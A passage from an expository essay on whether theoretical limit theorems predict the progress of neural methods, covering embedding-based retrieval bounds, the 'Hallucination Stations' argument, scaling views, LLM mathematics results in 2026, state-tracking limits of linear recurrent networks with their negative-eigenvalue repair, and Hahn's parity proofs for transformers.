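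A result about search engines gives the pessimists better evidence, because working systems failed badly on a test that researchers built from the theory. Many search systems turn each document and each query into a vector of d numbers, called an embedding, and return the k documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query's vector. The method is fast because the system can compute the document vectors in advance.

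A small example shows how the dimension d limits which results a system can return. Four documents lie at the north, east, south and west points of a circle. A query is also a point on the circle, and the system returns the two documents nearest to it, so k is 2. It can return north and east, or east and south, but no query returns north and south. In three dimensions, the four documents can lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and then every pair has a query that returns it.

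Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that all vectors have length 1, and that for every set of k documents some query scores each member of the set at least 2γ above every other document. The margin γ allows for noise. Take two different sets S and T, with queries u_S and u_T. Some document i is in S but not in T, and some document j is in T but not in S. If v_i and v_j are their vectors, then

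u_S · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 2γ and u_T · (v_j − v_i) ≥ 2γ.

Adding these gives (u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ. Two vectors of length 1 differ by at most 2, so u_S and u_T must lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that the number of sets is at most (1 + 1/γ)^d, or

d ≥ ln(number of sets) / ln(1 + 1/γ).

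With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, an embedding needs at least 12 dimensions to be able to return every possible pair of documents, at least 425 for every set of 100, and at least 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Most web search embeddings have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096.

This argument depends on the margin, because the limit comes from dimension and noise together. With unlimited precision, four dimensions are enough to retrieve any pair of documents from a collection of any size. Each document gets its own angle t and the coordinates (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t), scaled to length 1. The product (1 − cos(t − a))(1 − cos(t − b)) is zero at angles a and b and positive at every other angle. Multiplied out, it is a constant minus a weighted sum of the four coordinates, so a query with those weights scores the documents at a and b highest. The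 gaps between the scores become tiny as the collection grows, which makes the construction useless in practice.

Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT to see how well real systems do. Each of its 50,000 documents briefly describes an invented person and what they like. Each of its 1,000 queries has the form "who likes X?" and exactly two matching documents. All the matches come from a group of 46 people. Weller and colleagues chose that number because 46 people form 1,035 pairs, just over the number of queries, so nearly every pair is the answer to a query. A smaller version of the test contains only those 46 people's documents.

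| Method | How it compares query and document | Result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per document | one dot product | finds under 20% of the answers in its first 100 results on the full test, and under 60% in its first two on the small one | fails on this task |
| Several vectors per document | matches parts of the query to parts of the document | much better, though far from solving the task | few people have tried it on queries that need reasoning |
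| BM25, a formula based on shared words | in effect, a vector with one dimension per word | close to perfect on the full test | drops by more than 89% when the small test's documents use synonyms |
| A language model that reads everything at once (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | processes queries and documents together | 100% on the small test | unsuitable for a first search of a large collection |

The single-vector models had between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions. Training one model on similar examples raised the share of answers that appeared in its first ten results only from near zero to 2.8%, so a lack of such training does not seem to explain the models' failure.

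The theorem doesn't explain the failure either. For 1,000 pairs with γ = 0.1, the formula requires only three dimensions. When the researchers adjusted the vectors directly, with no language model involved, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents. Models with hundreds of times as many dimensions still failed, which the researchers take as a sign of other weaknesses in the architecture. Scores rose with dimension, so the number of dimensions does seem to matter, even when it is far above the minimum the theorem requires.

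This is roughly what one would expect from Minsky and Papert's argument. A proof identified a kind of task that is hard for the method, and real systems then failed on easy cases that the proof does not rule out. Other retrieval methods did much better, so the result should lower expectations for single-vector search on arbitrary queries much more than for neural search in general. The theorem also does not establish how well an engine could do if its users tolerated a few wrong results.

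### A budget of operations per token

Sikka and Sikka (2025) draw a much broader conclusion in *Hallucination Stations*, a paper that the press covered widely in January 2026. They argue that language models cannot carry out tasks above a certain complexity, or check whether another system has done so correctly. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, Sikka and Sikka estimate that the model performs about N²·d operations, whatever the input means. For example, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt.

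Sikka and Sikka then use the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, if one time limit grows sufficiently faster than another, some problems can be solved within the larger limit but not the smaller. Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or more, where n is less than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They also apply this to agents, which are systems that use a language model to take actions.

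For a single token the basic idea is sound. One pass through the network does a fixed amount of work, so it cannot solve a problem that needs more. The difficulty is showing that a particular task needs more. The hierarchy theorem proves only that some such problems exist. Its proof is a diagonal argument, which constructs a problem that every faster program gets wrong on at least one input. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) warns that the practical implications of diagonal arguments need careful discussion. A program that gets some inputs wrong may still be right on almost all the others. Sikka and Sikka accept that a model may happen to answer a prompt correctly even when the task needs more work than the model can do, but they count that answer as a hallucination too.

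Counting operations also fails to rule out a model solving their examples in one pass. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the standard method takes about n³ steps. But the prompt has to contain the matrices' 2n² entries, so N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴, which by their own count gives the model more than enough operations. They also say that checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes, unless one uses shortcuts such as approximations. But an exact method from 1962 takes on the order of n²2ⁿ steps, or about 420 million for 20 cities, less than 1% of what the small Llama model uses on 17 tokens. A model might still be unable to solve either problem in one pass, since the operations also have to occur in a suitable order.

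The larger problem is that models write more than one token. If each token takes N²·d operations, an answer of n tokens takes at least n·N²·d, which exceeds n³ because N is larger than n. The computation available for a whole answer grows with its length, so the bound for one token does not determine what the model can do. The theorems on chain of thought, discussed later, show that a transformer can use the extra steps. Sikka and Sikka's first example involves the same confusion. Listing all strings of k tokens from a vocabulary of two takes any machine at least 2ᵏ steps, because it must write 2ᵏ strings. They also say that a model could not state how many strings there are, but the short formula 2ᵏ gives the number.

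They reply to this objection briefly, with intuitions that they say they will analyse more rigorously later. First, each token still comes from the same limited operation, and a single step of the reasoning may be too complex for it. This is unconvincing for any task that a computer can perform, since a program breaks the task into very small steps. Second, models may write far fewer reasoning tokens than many tasks require. This is a fair point, since solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, and a model that has to write out each one may well run out of tokens. But developers can raise the token limit, and the tasks that exceed it are long for any machine.

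The argument is weaker when a model can call a program. The model can write a few lines of code that solve the puzzle, and an ordinary computer then performs the million moves outside the network. Sikka and Sikka mention composite systems and rigorous tools as ways to mitigate the limits. They also concede that their work concerns individual models and that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". These concessions remove most of the support for their claim about agents, because an agent typically runs a model many times and gives it access to other software. The argument is still a reason to distrust a model that answers a long calculation immediately, without intermediate steps or a program.

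## The case that limits should count for little

Many people in AI would give even a correctly applied limit theorem little weight, because they think measured progress is better evidence of what a method can do. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a well-known statement of the outlook behind this view, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more and more computation eventually outperform the alternatives, because computation keeps getting cheaper. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition and computer vision, methods that learned from data overtook methods built on expert knowledge.

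Sutton doesn't discuss limit theorems, but his cases bear on them indirectly. People who cite a limit often then argue that the method lacks some structure it needs, and experts have often been wrong about which structures a task needs. But his lesson applies only to methods that keep improving with more computation, and a limit theorem can show that a method doesn't. If each detector in a perceptron covers only a few points, adding more detectors never enables it to compute parity, no matter how much computation is available.

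The essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, went further after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples although nobody had designed it to. Gwern had expected the gains from size to be fading by about 100 billion parameters, but they were not. He defends what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis, which is that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on varied data. In his view, critics imagined that the flaws of existing systems would never go away. He thinks people should ask "whether there is any way which it might work". This puts a heavy burden on pessimists, who must rule out every way a method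 might succeed when a limit theorem rules out only one.

Gwern's main evidence is a curve relating the average error in predicting text to C, the amount of computation used in training. For GPT-3 and its smaller relatives, the error was about 2.57 × C^−0.048, so a thousand times more computation would lower it by about 28%. However, a model could fail at a particular function at every size while the average error kept falling almost as before. For example, Gwern estimates that guessing at random between "he" and "she", rather than always choosing correctly, adds less than 0.02 bits per character to a model's error.

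Gwern replies that the last small gains in prediction require real reasoning, so a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to reason. He admits that this argument used to feel like a magic trick to him, because many methods that are universal in theory are useless in practice, and no one could prove that the models weren't "fundamentally broken". It took GPT-3's results to persuade him.

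### Dropping a premise

A research programme can survive a limit theorem if researchers change the method so that one of the theorem's premises no longer holds, as they did when they gave neural networks trainable hidden layers. Liu argues in *The Perceptron Controversy* that neural networks declined in the 1960s because of technical limits to scaling and revived in the 1980s because backpropagation removed those limits.

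Gwern thinks even the transformer was replaceable, because recurrent networks, which read a text one step at a time and carry a memory forward, would probably have worked too. He sees efficiency as the transformer's main advantage. But his example also shows that dropping a premise can make a method less efficient. Large recurrent networks are much more expensive to train, so a developer who wants their step-by-step memory may have to give up some of the training efficiency that made large models possible. There is a similar trade-off in search, where a system that stops using one vector per document loses much of its speed.

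Finding a replacement can also take a long time. Twenty-five years passed between Hawkins's 1961 remark about hidden layers and the spread of backpropagation. Someone who predicted in 1961 that the training problem would hold the field back for ten years would have been right, even though a way around it existed.

The perceptron is also a biased example, since people retell its story mainly because neural networks came back. They tend to forget approaches whose limits held. Few people, for example, cite n-gram models as a case in which a limit was a good guide to an approach's future. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it. It can't reliably close a bracket that opened further back, because two texts that differ only in that bracket lead to the same prediction. Lengthening the memory by one word multiplies the number of possible contexts by the size of the vocabulary.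 With 50,000 words, a memory of four words gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ contexts, nearly all of which never occur in any training text. N-gram models were useful for decades, but researchers did not find a practical way to give them a long memory, and eventually replaced them with neural networks.

This kind of forgetting can distort the record badly. Suppose that 20 approaches ran into a limit and four escaped it, and that people now remember those four but only two of the other 16. Two-thirds of the remembered approaches escaped, although the true rate was one in five. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a complete list from which to calculate the real ones.

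Sutton's cases have a similar weakness, since he chose fields in which computation had already won. His speech recognition example also shows that whether an approach succeeds can depend on how broadly it is defined. Hidden Markov models, a statistical method, beat hand-coded knowledge about words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later did much better. Someone who bet on hidden Markov models in the 1970s would eventually have lost, despite being right about statistics and computation.

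### Tasks of bounded size

Most limit theorems are asymptotic, but nobody needs to solve problems of unbounded length. On Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted line, 24 layers are enough to track about 310 permutations, and a chess game of 40 moves a side has 80 moves. If following a chess move were no harder than following a permutation, the theorem about arbitrarily long sequences would not matter for chess.

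This is a good reply to anyone who treats a theorem about arbitrarily long inputs as proof of failure on short ones, but it doesn't explain how the model handles the short ones. There are a million pairs of numbers between 0 and 999, and a large network could memorise all their sums. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so adding those requires a general procedure. Gwern expects training to find one. He guesses that the procedure takes up about as much of a network as tens of thousands of memorised sums, so with enough varied examples it would fit the data using less of the network than memorising would. The fact that the task is bounded doesn't support this claim about training.

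A bound that doesn't matter now may also matter later, because people who give a model a question today may later give it a software project with tens of thousands of changes to track. And systems can fail on problems much smaller than those a theorem proves they can't solve, as the single-vector search models did on a collection of 46 documents.

Dismissing the hardest inputs because they are rare is also risky. Gwern himself argues that people differ little in everyday actions and much more in rare and novel choices, where one bad decision among millions can put someone in jail or kill them. If this is true of machines as well, a model that errs only on unusual inputs may still be unfit for important work.

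### People without paper

People also fail at the functions that appear in limit theorems. Block pointed this out about parity in 1970, and few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. Yet people who cannot do these things prove theorems and run hospitals, so a system can be capable without being able to compute parity unaided.

A more general version of the argument starts from the fact that every physical system is finite. Even a brain fails on long enough inputs, so the mere existence of a limit can't distinguish approaches that will succeed from those that won't. Expectations should depend on where the limit lies and what the system can do about it.

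People can often work around their limits. Someone checking whether a row of 200 digits contains an odd or even number of 1s can go through it one digit at a time, using a pencil mark to keep track of the answer so far. The fair comparison is therefore between a person with time and paper and a model that can write down intermediate steps or run a program. A model that has to answer at once is more like a person who gets only a glance at the digits. The comparison supports giving limits little weight only if the model, like a person, can identify when a task requires these aids.

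Models also have different strengths and weaknesses from people. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter describes two models that tied for 27th place with 46 of the world's best high-school mathematics students. Like those students, the models solved the first five problems but not the very hard sixth. But in his own work as a mathematics professor, Vatter finds that models often stumble on basic logic, even when they can solve problems that people need years of study to approach. Solving a hard problem is therefore weaker evidence that a model can do the easy steps within it than that a person can, so a limit that is harmless in people may still matter in a model.

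### Mathematics in 2026

Language models also kept improving after researchers had published limits on transformers. Mathematics is a demanding test because a single mistake can ruin a proof with many steps. In May 2026 the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers reported on a result that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had found in under two hours. He judged it to be at the level of "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD" (quoted in Logic Matters, *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*, 2026).

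Three months later, OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called the results "extraordinarily impressive". One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, roughly a group that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate arbitrarily well. Another concerned the largest number of points that can be joined in pairs by lines of k colours without creating a triangle whose sides are all the same colour. Giving each point a different string of k bits, and colouring each line by the first bit in which its ends differ, works for 2ᵏ points. A better method, based on splitting the lines between five points into two triangle-free sets, reaches 5^(k/2) points, or 3,125 instead of 1,024 for ten colours. OpenAI's proof shows that, for every fixed c, the largest possible number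 exceeds cᵏ once k is large enough. Gowers had once worked on this problem and had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

Anyone who had concluded from the theorems that language models would never do serious mathematics was wrong. But ten solved problems do not give a success rate without the number of problems the models tried. Gowers thinks that models are still not better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because if they were, they are fast enough that they would be producing a flood of results.

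The successes also do not show that the models compute the functions the theorems rule out. Gowers notes that the most famous results are almost all examples or counterexamples, which suit a system that can try many ideas. According to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), the model that refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial maps have an inverse, seems to have combined learned intuition with extensive search, and its counterexample was quick to check. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a reliable check exists, the chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds is more than 99%. A model can therefore solve a very hard problem even if any one attempt will almost certainly fail.

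It is also unclear which model class produced these results. OpenAI has not published the full designs of its recent models. These models write long intermediate text before they answer, which puts them outside theorems about a single pass through a transformer, and they may differ in other ways from the models those theorems cover. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that many of the advances came from systems based on general-purpose language models without special mathematical training. That supports Sutton's preference for general methods, but a model with general training can still have an unusual architecture. The results are therefore strong evidence that the research programme was not stuck, but weak evidence that the transformer described in the theorems would have been enough.

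Gowers also describes a weakness, the lack of a "nose" for whether an approach is getting anywhere. When he discusses open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, it often proposes ideas that look much less promising once he has thought them through. It also tends to write that it has reduced the question to a narrower one, which sounds encouraging at first but less so after five such reductions without obvious progress. Experts who examine the successful proofs closely often find that the approach was not all that novel. A nose matters most when a search branches many times. If there are ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ paths, but a mathematician who can discard all but two options at each step has only about a million paths to search.

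He offers two possible reasons for the weakness, and neither is a limit on expressive power. Published proofs leave out the dead ends that mathematicians explored, so models see few examples of good and bad directions. And a system fast enough to try many unpromising ideas has less need to learn which ones to skip. As The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* stresses, he does not predict that models will stall, and he thinks they will probably acquire this judgement quite soon. He would be confident that they had it if one produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which greatly improved on the previous bounds by a method unlike anything he had thought of trying.

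## The case that limits show which part of a method must change

Linear recurrent networks show more clearly than OpenAI's unpublished designs how much a limit theorem matters, because researchers published every step from the proof of a limit to the change that removed it.

They also illustrate the third view, that a limit theorem lowers confidence only in versions of a method that satisfy the theorem's premises, and that designers can use it to see what they could change. People who hold this view take limits more seriously than Gwern does, because anyone who intends to keep the premises has to accept the theorem's conclusion in full.

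### Linear recurrent networks

A transformer's attention layer compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A recurrent network keeps a state of fixed size and updates it once per token. Traditional recurrent networks pass the state through a nonlinear function at every step, so the computer must finish one step before starting the next, which makes training on long texts slow.

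Linear recurrent networks leave the nonlinear function out of the update. If the state is a single number h, the update is

h(t) = a(t)·h(t−1) + b(t),

where the model can compute a(t) and b(t) from the current token. Two steps in a row amount to one step of the same form:

a(2)·(a(1)·h + b(1)) + b(2) = a(2)a(1)·h + (a(2)b(1) + b(2)).

A computer can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, all at the same time, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. It reaches the final state of a 1,024-token text in ten rounds.

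In practice the state contains many numbers, and a matrix A(t) takes the place of a(t). State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, are one family of these networks. S4 uses the same matrix at every step. Mamba's matrices depend on the token, but they are diagonal, so they rescale each number in the state separately and never mix them. For a state of 128 numbers, merging two diagonal matrices takes 128 multiplications, while merging two full matrices takes about two million by the standard method.

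### The limit on S4 and Mamba

The designers of state-space models hoped that a recurrent state would let the models track a sequence of changes, which transformers find hard. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that S4 and Mamba have much the same limit as transformers, because everything they can compute lies in TC0. Tracking permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. If NC1 is larger than TC0, as most specialists believe, no S4 or Mamba model can track these permutations through sequences of every length.

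The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, numbers whose precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, and matrices that are either diagonal or the same at every step. To find the state after many steps, the model in effect has to multiply many matrices. If the matrices are diagonal, this only requires multiplying lists of numbers, which circuits of fixed depth can do. Diagonal matrices also give the same product in any order, whereas the order of permutations matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two letters and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in reverse order gives CAB.

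Merrill and colleagues also connected the problem to chess. They found a sequence of twelve legal moves that swaps two pieces and leaves the rest of the board unchanged. Following a game when each move is given only by its start and target squares is therefore at least as hard as following permutations. Standard notation, which also names the piece, may make the task easier.

In the experiments, a model read a sequence and had to give the running result after every element. When the elements were permutations, a traditional recurrent network with one layer learned to do this for sequences of any length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, as one would expect from the theorem. But they also needed more layers on a second task where order matters, even though TC0 circuits can solve it. The theorem therefore doesn't fully explain the failures.

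Merrill and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first puts a nonlinear function back into the update, which makes the model hard to run in parallel. The second uses full matrices that depend on the token. A single layer of this second kind learned all the tasks, and computers can still run it in parallel by merging its steps in pairs. The researchers left open whether it would be practical in a large language model, partly because a long product of matrices can make the training signal vanish or explode.

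### Parity and negative numbers

Mamba also fails at parity, even though the theorem does not rule this task out, since parity is in TC0. In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) traced this failure to a different design choice, the use of only positive factors. They proved that a diagonal model with this restriction cannot compute parity for sequences of arbitrary length if its numbers have finite precision.

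The case where the state is a single number shows why. With b(t) = 0, the update is h(t) = a(t)·h(t−1). To compute parity, the model starts from h = 1 and uses a(t) = −1 when the input is 1 and a(t) = 1 when the input is 0. The state is then −1 whenever the number of 1s so far is odd. The last column of the table shows a model that can use only positive factors and halves the state at every 1.

| Input | a(t) | State | Number of 1s so far | State if each 1 halves it |
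|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1, odd | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1, odd | 1/2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 2, even | 1/4 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 3, odd | 1/8 |

Multiplying the state by positive factors can never change its sign. With exact arithmetic, you could still tell from the size of the state in the last column how many 1s the model had read. But in the standard 16-bit floating-point format, the state becomes zero after 25 of them and stays there. Adding 1 to the state for every 1 also fails eventually, because a count in that format stops increasing at 2,048.

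*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof to models whose matrices are not diagonal, such as DeltaNet. DeltaNet uses the matrix I − βkkᵀ, where k is a vector of length 1 and β is a number between 0 and 1, both computed from the token. The matrix multiplies the part of the state that points along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged. Its eigenvalues are therefore 1 − β and 1, which are never negative. DeltaNet's matrices mix the numbers in the state, which violates a premise of Merrill and colleagues' theorem, but the extended proof shows that DeltaNet still cannot compute parity. A model that falls outside one proof of failure may therefore still be covered by another.

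The repair for DeltaNet is to double β, which makes the matrix I − 2βkkᵀ and lets the eigenvalue take any value from −1 to 1. For example, let k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 1. The original matrix turns the state (5, 3) into (4, 4) and loses the information about which number was larger. The new matrix swaps the two numbers, giving (3, 5). In Mamba, the corresponding change replaces each factor s, which lies between 0 and 1, with 2s − 1. Neither change adds appreciable computation.

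Grazzi and colleagues trained the models on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. In their scores, 0 is the level of random guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the best of three runs:

| Model | Eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
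| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |
| Transformer | not applicable | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |

The repair solved parity for both models, but only DeltaNet became good at modular arithmetic, which is arithmetic with remainders. Another theorem in the paper explains the difference. To count in threes, a state has to return to its starting point after exactly three steps, like an arrow that turns 120 degrees at each step. Repeatedly multiplying by the same real number can make the state alternate between two values but not cycle through three. Mamba's diagonal matrices can only multiply each number in the state separately, while DeltaNet can combine two reflections to produce a rotation.

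### Permutations

Grazzi and colleagues tested whether models could track permutations of five objects. DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task with a single layer when the input contained only swaps of two objects, but no model they tested got an entire sequence of 30 arbitrary permutations right. Each DeltaNet update can make one swap, and a permutation of five objects may need four. When the researchers spread each permutation over four tokens, a five-layer DeltaNet could follow about 50 permutations.

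*DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) builds this remedy into the model. The network makes several updates for each token. With n updates, one layer can carry out any permutation that moves at most n + 1 objects, so four updates are enough for five objects. In experiments, one layer with two updates per token learned permutations of three objects, while DeltaNet needed three layers. The recurrence's running time grows in proportion to the number of updates, so a designer can choose how much speed to give up for better tracking.

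### Language models since the repair

The repair had mixed effects on language tasks in the first tests. Grazzi and colleagues trained versions of DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters. The version with negative eigenvalues predicted code and mathematical text better, but its average accuracy on standard language benchmarks was 52.4%, compared with 53.1% for the original. They suggested that the model might need more training data to benefit from the extra expressive power. In smaller Mamba models, the change made predictions worse even on code and mathematics.

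Several large released models now combine attention with layers derived from DeltaNet, but not all of them use the repair. *Olmo Hybrid* reports that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 kept the original eigenvalue range. The Olmo Hybrid model, which has 7 billion parameters and which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2026, uses the extended range. A repair that needs little extra compute can be public for more than a year and still be missing from some of the main systems that could use it. Its modest effect on ordinary language benchmarks may be one reason.

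Olmo Hybrid combines attention and recurrent layers because each has a limit that the other lacks. Attention is good at recall, such as finding one entry in a long list, but cannot track arbitrary changes of state. A recurrent layer can track them, but its fixed-size state cannot store a list of unlimited length. Some tasks need both abilities, such as running a program that repeatedly swaps the values of five variables and then uses one of them to look up an entry in a list. The Olmo Hybrid paper proves that a hybrid can do this for any number of swaps and any length of list, and that neither kind of layer can do so alone if the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ.

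They also tested the effect of negative eigenvalues directly on small models. On sequences of 128 updates, a hybrid with negative eigenvalues tracked the state almost perfectly, while one without them was right 36% of the time. A purely recurrent model without them scored 22%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five answers. Removing negative eigenvalues did not affect the hybrid's recall.

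The large hybrid model did better than Olmo 3, a transformer of similar size with largely the same training. It reached the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, with 49% fewer training tokens. After a second stage of training, it scored 43.1% on a harder version of that test, compared with 36.6% for Olmo 3. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of negative eigenvalues, because Olmo 3 has no recurrent layers. The gains also don't quite match what the theory of state tracking would suggest. Running code is the designers' main example of a task that needs state tracking, yet the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on code after the first stage of training (17.1% against 19.6%) and only slightly higher after the second (32.9% against 32.1%).

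To explain the broader gains, the designers suggest that ordinary text reflects many small computational tasks, and that a model that can express more of them may learn more from the same amount of text. They leave this hypothesis for others to test. So far, the evidence that negative eigenvalues help is strong for synthetic tasks but weak for ordinary language. The evidence for hybrids as a whole is good for both.

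### Theorems as design specifications

Guo (2026), who has worked on both proofs and commercial AI systems, turns this way of using theorems into a general method. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo proposes writing every impossibility result as a specification with three parts: a boundary that engineers can compute, the penalty for crossing it, and a rule for designing around it. The thesis contains sixteen of these specifications. One covers systems that retrieve documents and then write an answer from them. Guo argues that engineers need at least as many independent measures as such a system has stages, so no single score can diagnose it.

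The format is useful because an engineer who knows that a model fails beyond some length also needs to know how quickly it gets worse, which a bare theorem usually leaves out, and what to use instead. But a specification is unreliable if its stated limit is wrong. Guo's main example is a limit on how many steps of reasoning a transformer can carry out accurately, which depends on the network's number of layers and width and which training cannot change. Guo reports values between 19 and 31 for twelve architectures. If the limit is meant to apply to sequential tasks in general, it is hard to reconcile with Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted line, which implies that a trained 24-layer transformer tracks about 310 permutations, although the two measures may count steps differently.

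Guo's claim that every fundamental limit of AI is a design rule goes too far, because some limits leave designers with no acceptable alternative. Even good rules can be hard to combine. The thesis groups its specifications into four areas, and Guo proved a combined result for only one of the six possible pairs.

### What a repair costs and how long it takes

The most practical objection to the third view is that some premises are worth keeping despite the limits they bring, because dropping them may sacrifice what makes a method useful, such as the speed of single-vector search. For state-space models, restoring the nonlinear function would give up much of their parallelism. Olmo Hybrid therefore argues for architectures that express as many naturally occurring problems as possible while remaining trainable at scale. If another standard conjecture holds, an architecture that can express every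 problem solvable in polynomial time cannot process long sequences efficiently in parallel.

Even doubling β or replacing s with 2s − 1 can cause numerical problems. Mamba2 and some related models multiply long lists of factors by adding their logarithms, which improves accuracy, but these changes allow negative factors, which have no real logarithm. Their developers would have to give up that technique or find a substitute. In Grazzi and colleagues' experiments, training remained stable without any change to the learning rate. Adding attention to a recurrent model increases memory use. For a text of about 32,000 tokens, a full attention layer in Olmo 3's configuration needs 512 MiB, while one of the hybrid's recurrent layers needs about 1 MiB.

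The time needed to find a repair also varies. Researchers found one for parity in linear recurrent networks within months of the proof, but the training method that perceptrons lacked took decades to arrive and spread. A five-year forecast has to include the possibility that nobody finds an acceptable repair in that time. The third view includes no estimate of that probability, so a forecaster has to estimate it separately for each version of the method, as in the calculation by branches later on.

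Designers also can't learn from a proof which premise is easiest to drop. To avoid the limit in Merrill and colleagues' theorem, they could let the number of layers grow with the input, restore the nonlinear function or use full matrices. They could also let the model write out intermediate steps, as developers do with transformers. The proof gives no reason to prefer any of these changes, and the sign of the eigenvalues plays no part in it. Researchers found the easier change, allowing negative eigenvalues, by studying parity, a much simpler task that the theorem had not ruled out.

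## Does the proof cover the system being forecast? The transformer results

A limit on transformers matters for a forecast only if the future system will satisfy the theorem's premises. This is hard to judge because researchers have proved limits for several idealised versions of the transformer, and a task that is impossible for one version can be possible for another. For current systems, the most important premise is that the model answers after a single pass through the network, and developers have largely stopped building systems that work this way.

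### One pass through a transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors go through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

The attention step computes three new vectors at every position: a query q, a key k and a value v. Position i gives position j the score

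s_ij = q_i · k_j / √m,

where m is the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_in)).

Position i then receives the weighted average α_i1 v_1 + … + α_in v_n. If three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A layer usually does this several times in parallel with different queries, keys and values, and each copy is called an attention head.

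A layer needs only the output of the layer below, so it can process all positions at the same time. The number of layers, which developers choose before training, therefore determines the number of sequential steps. A network with 96 layers performs 96 rounds of attention whether the prompt has ten tokens or 100,000. The longer prompt takes far more computation but no more sequential steps. A traditional recurrent network would need 100,000 sequential steps to process it.

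Many of the proofs concern encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Current language models are decoders, in which a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. But Kolaitis and Sengupta note in their August 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that encoders are strictly more powerful than decoders that write no intermediate text, so a limit on encoders applies to those decoders too.

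### Hahn's two results on parity

Hahn (2019) proved the first explicit limits on attention, in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. One assumes hard attention, in which each head takes the value from only the highest-scoring position. Trained models instead use a weighted average over all positions, although Hahn cites evidence that their heads often concentrate on one or a few.

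Hahn proved that, for any hard-attention transformer and a long string of bits, one can fix a small share of the bits, say 10%, so that the output depends on at most c of the others, where c does not grow with the length of the string. If the string is long enough, some of the unfixed bits have no effect on the output. Flipping one of them changes the string's parity but not the output, so the transformer must get the parity wrong for one of the two strings. The result holds for weights of any size and for unlimited precision.

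The proof fixes bits that attract attention. If a head gives its highest score to a fixed bit, it never attends to bits that could only score lower. Fixing a small share of the bits is enough to restrict every head in the first layer to a few inputs, and the same argument then applies to the second layer, and so on. The proof requires the number of layers to stay the same as the input grows.

Hard attention can still handle some tasks that involve the whole input. To check that a string contains only 1s, a head can look for a 0. The proof doesn't apply to this task because fixing a single bit at 0 determines the answer, whereas parity remains undetermined until every bit is fixed.

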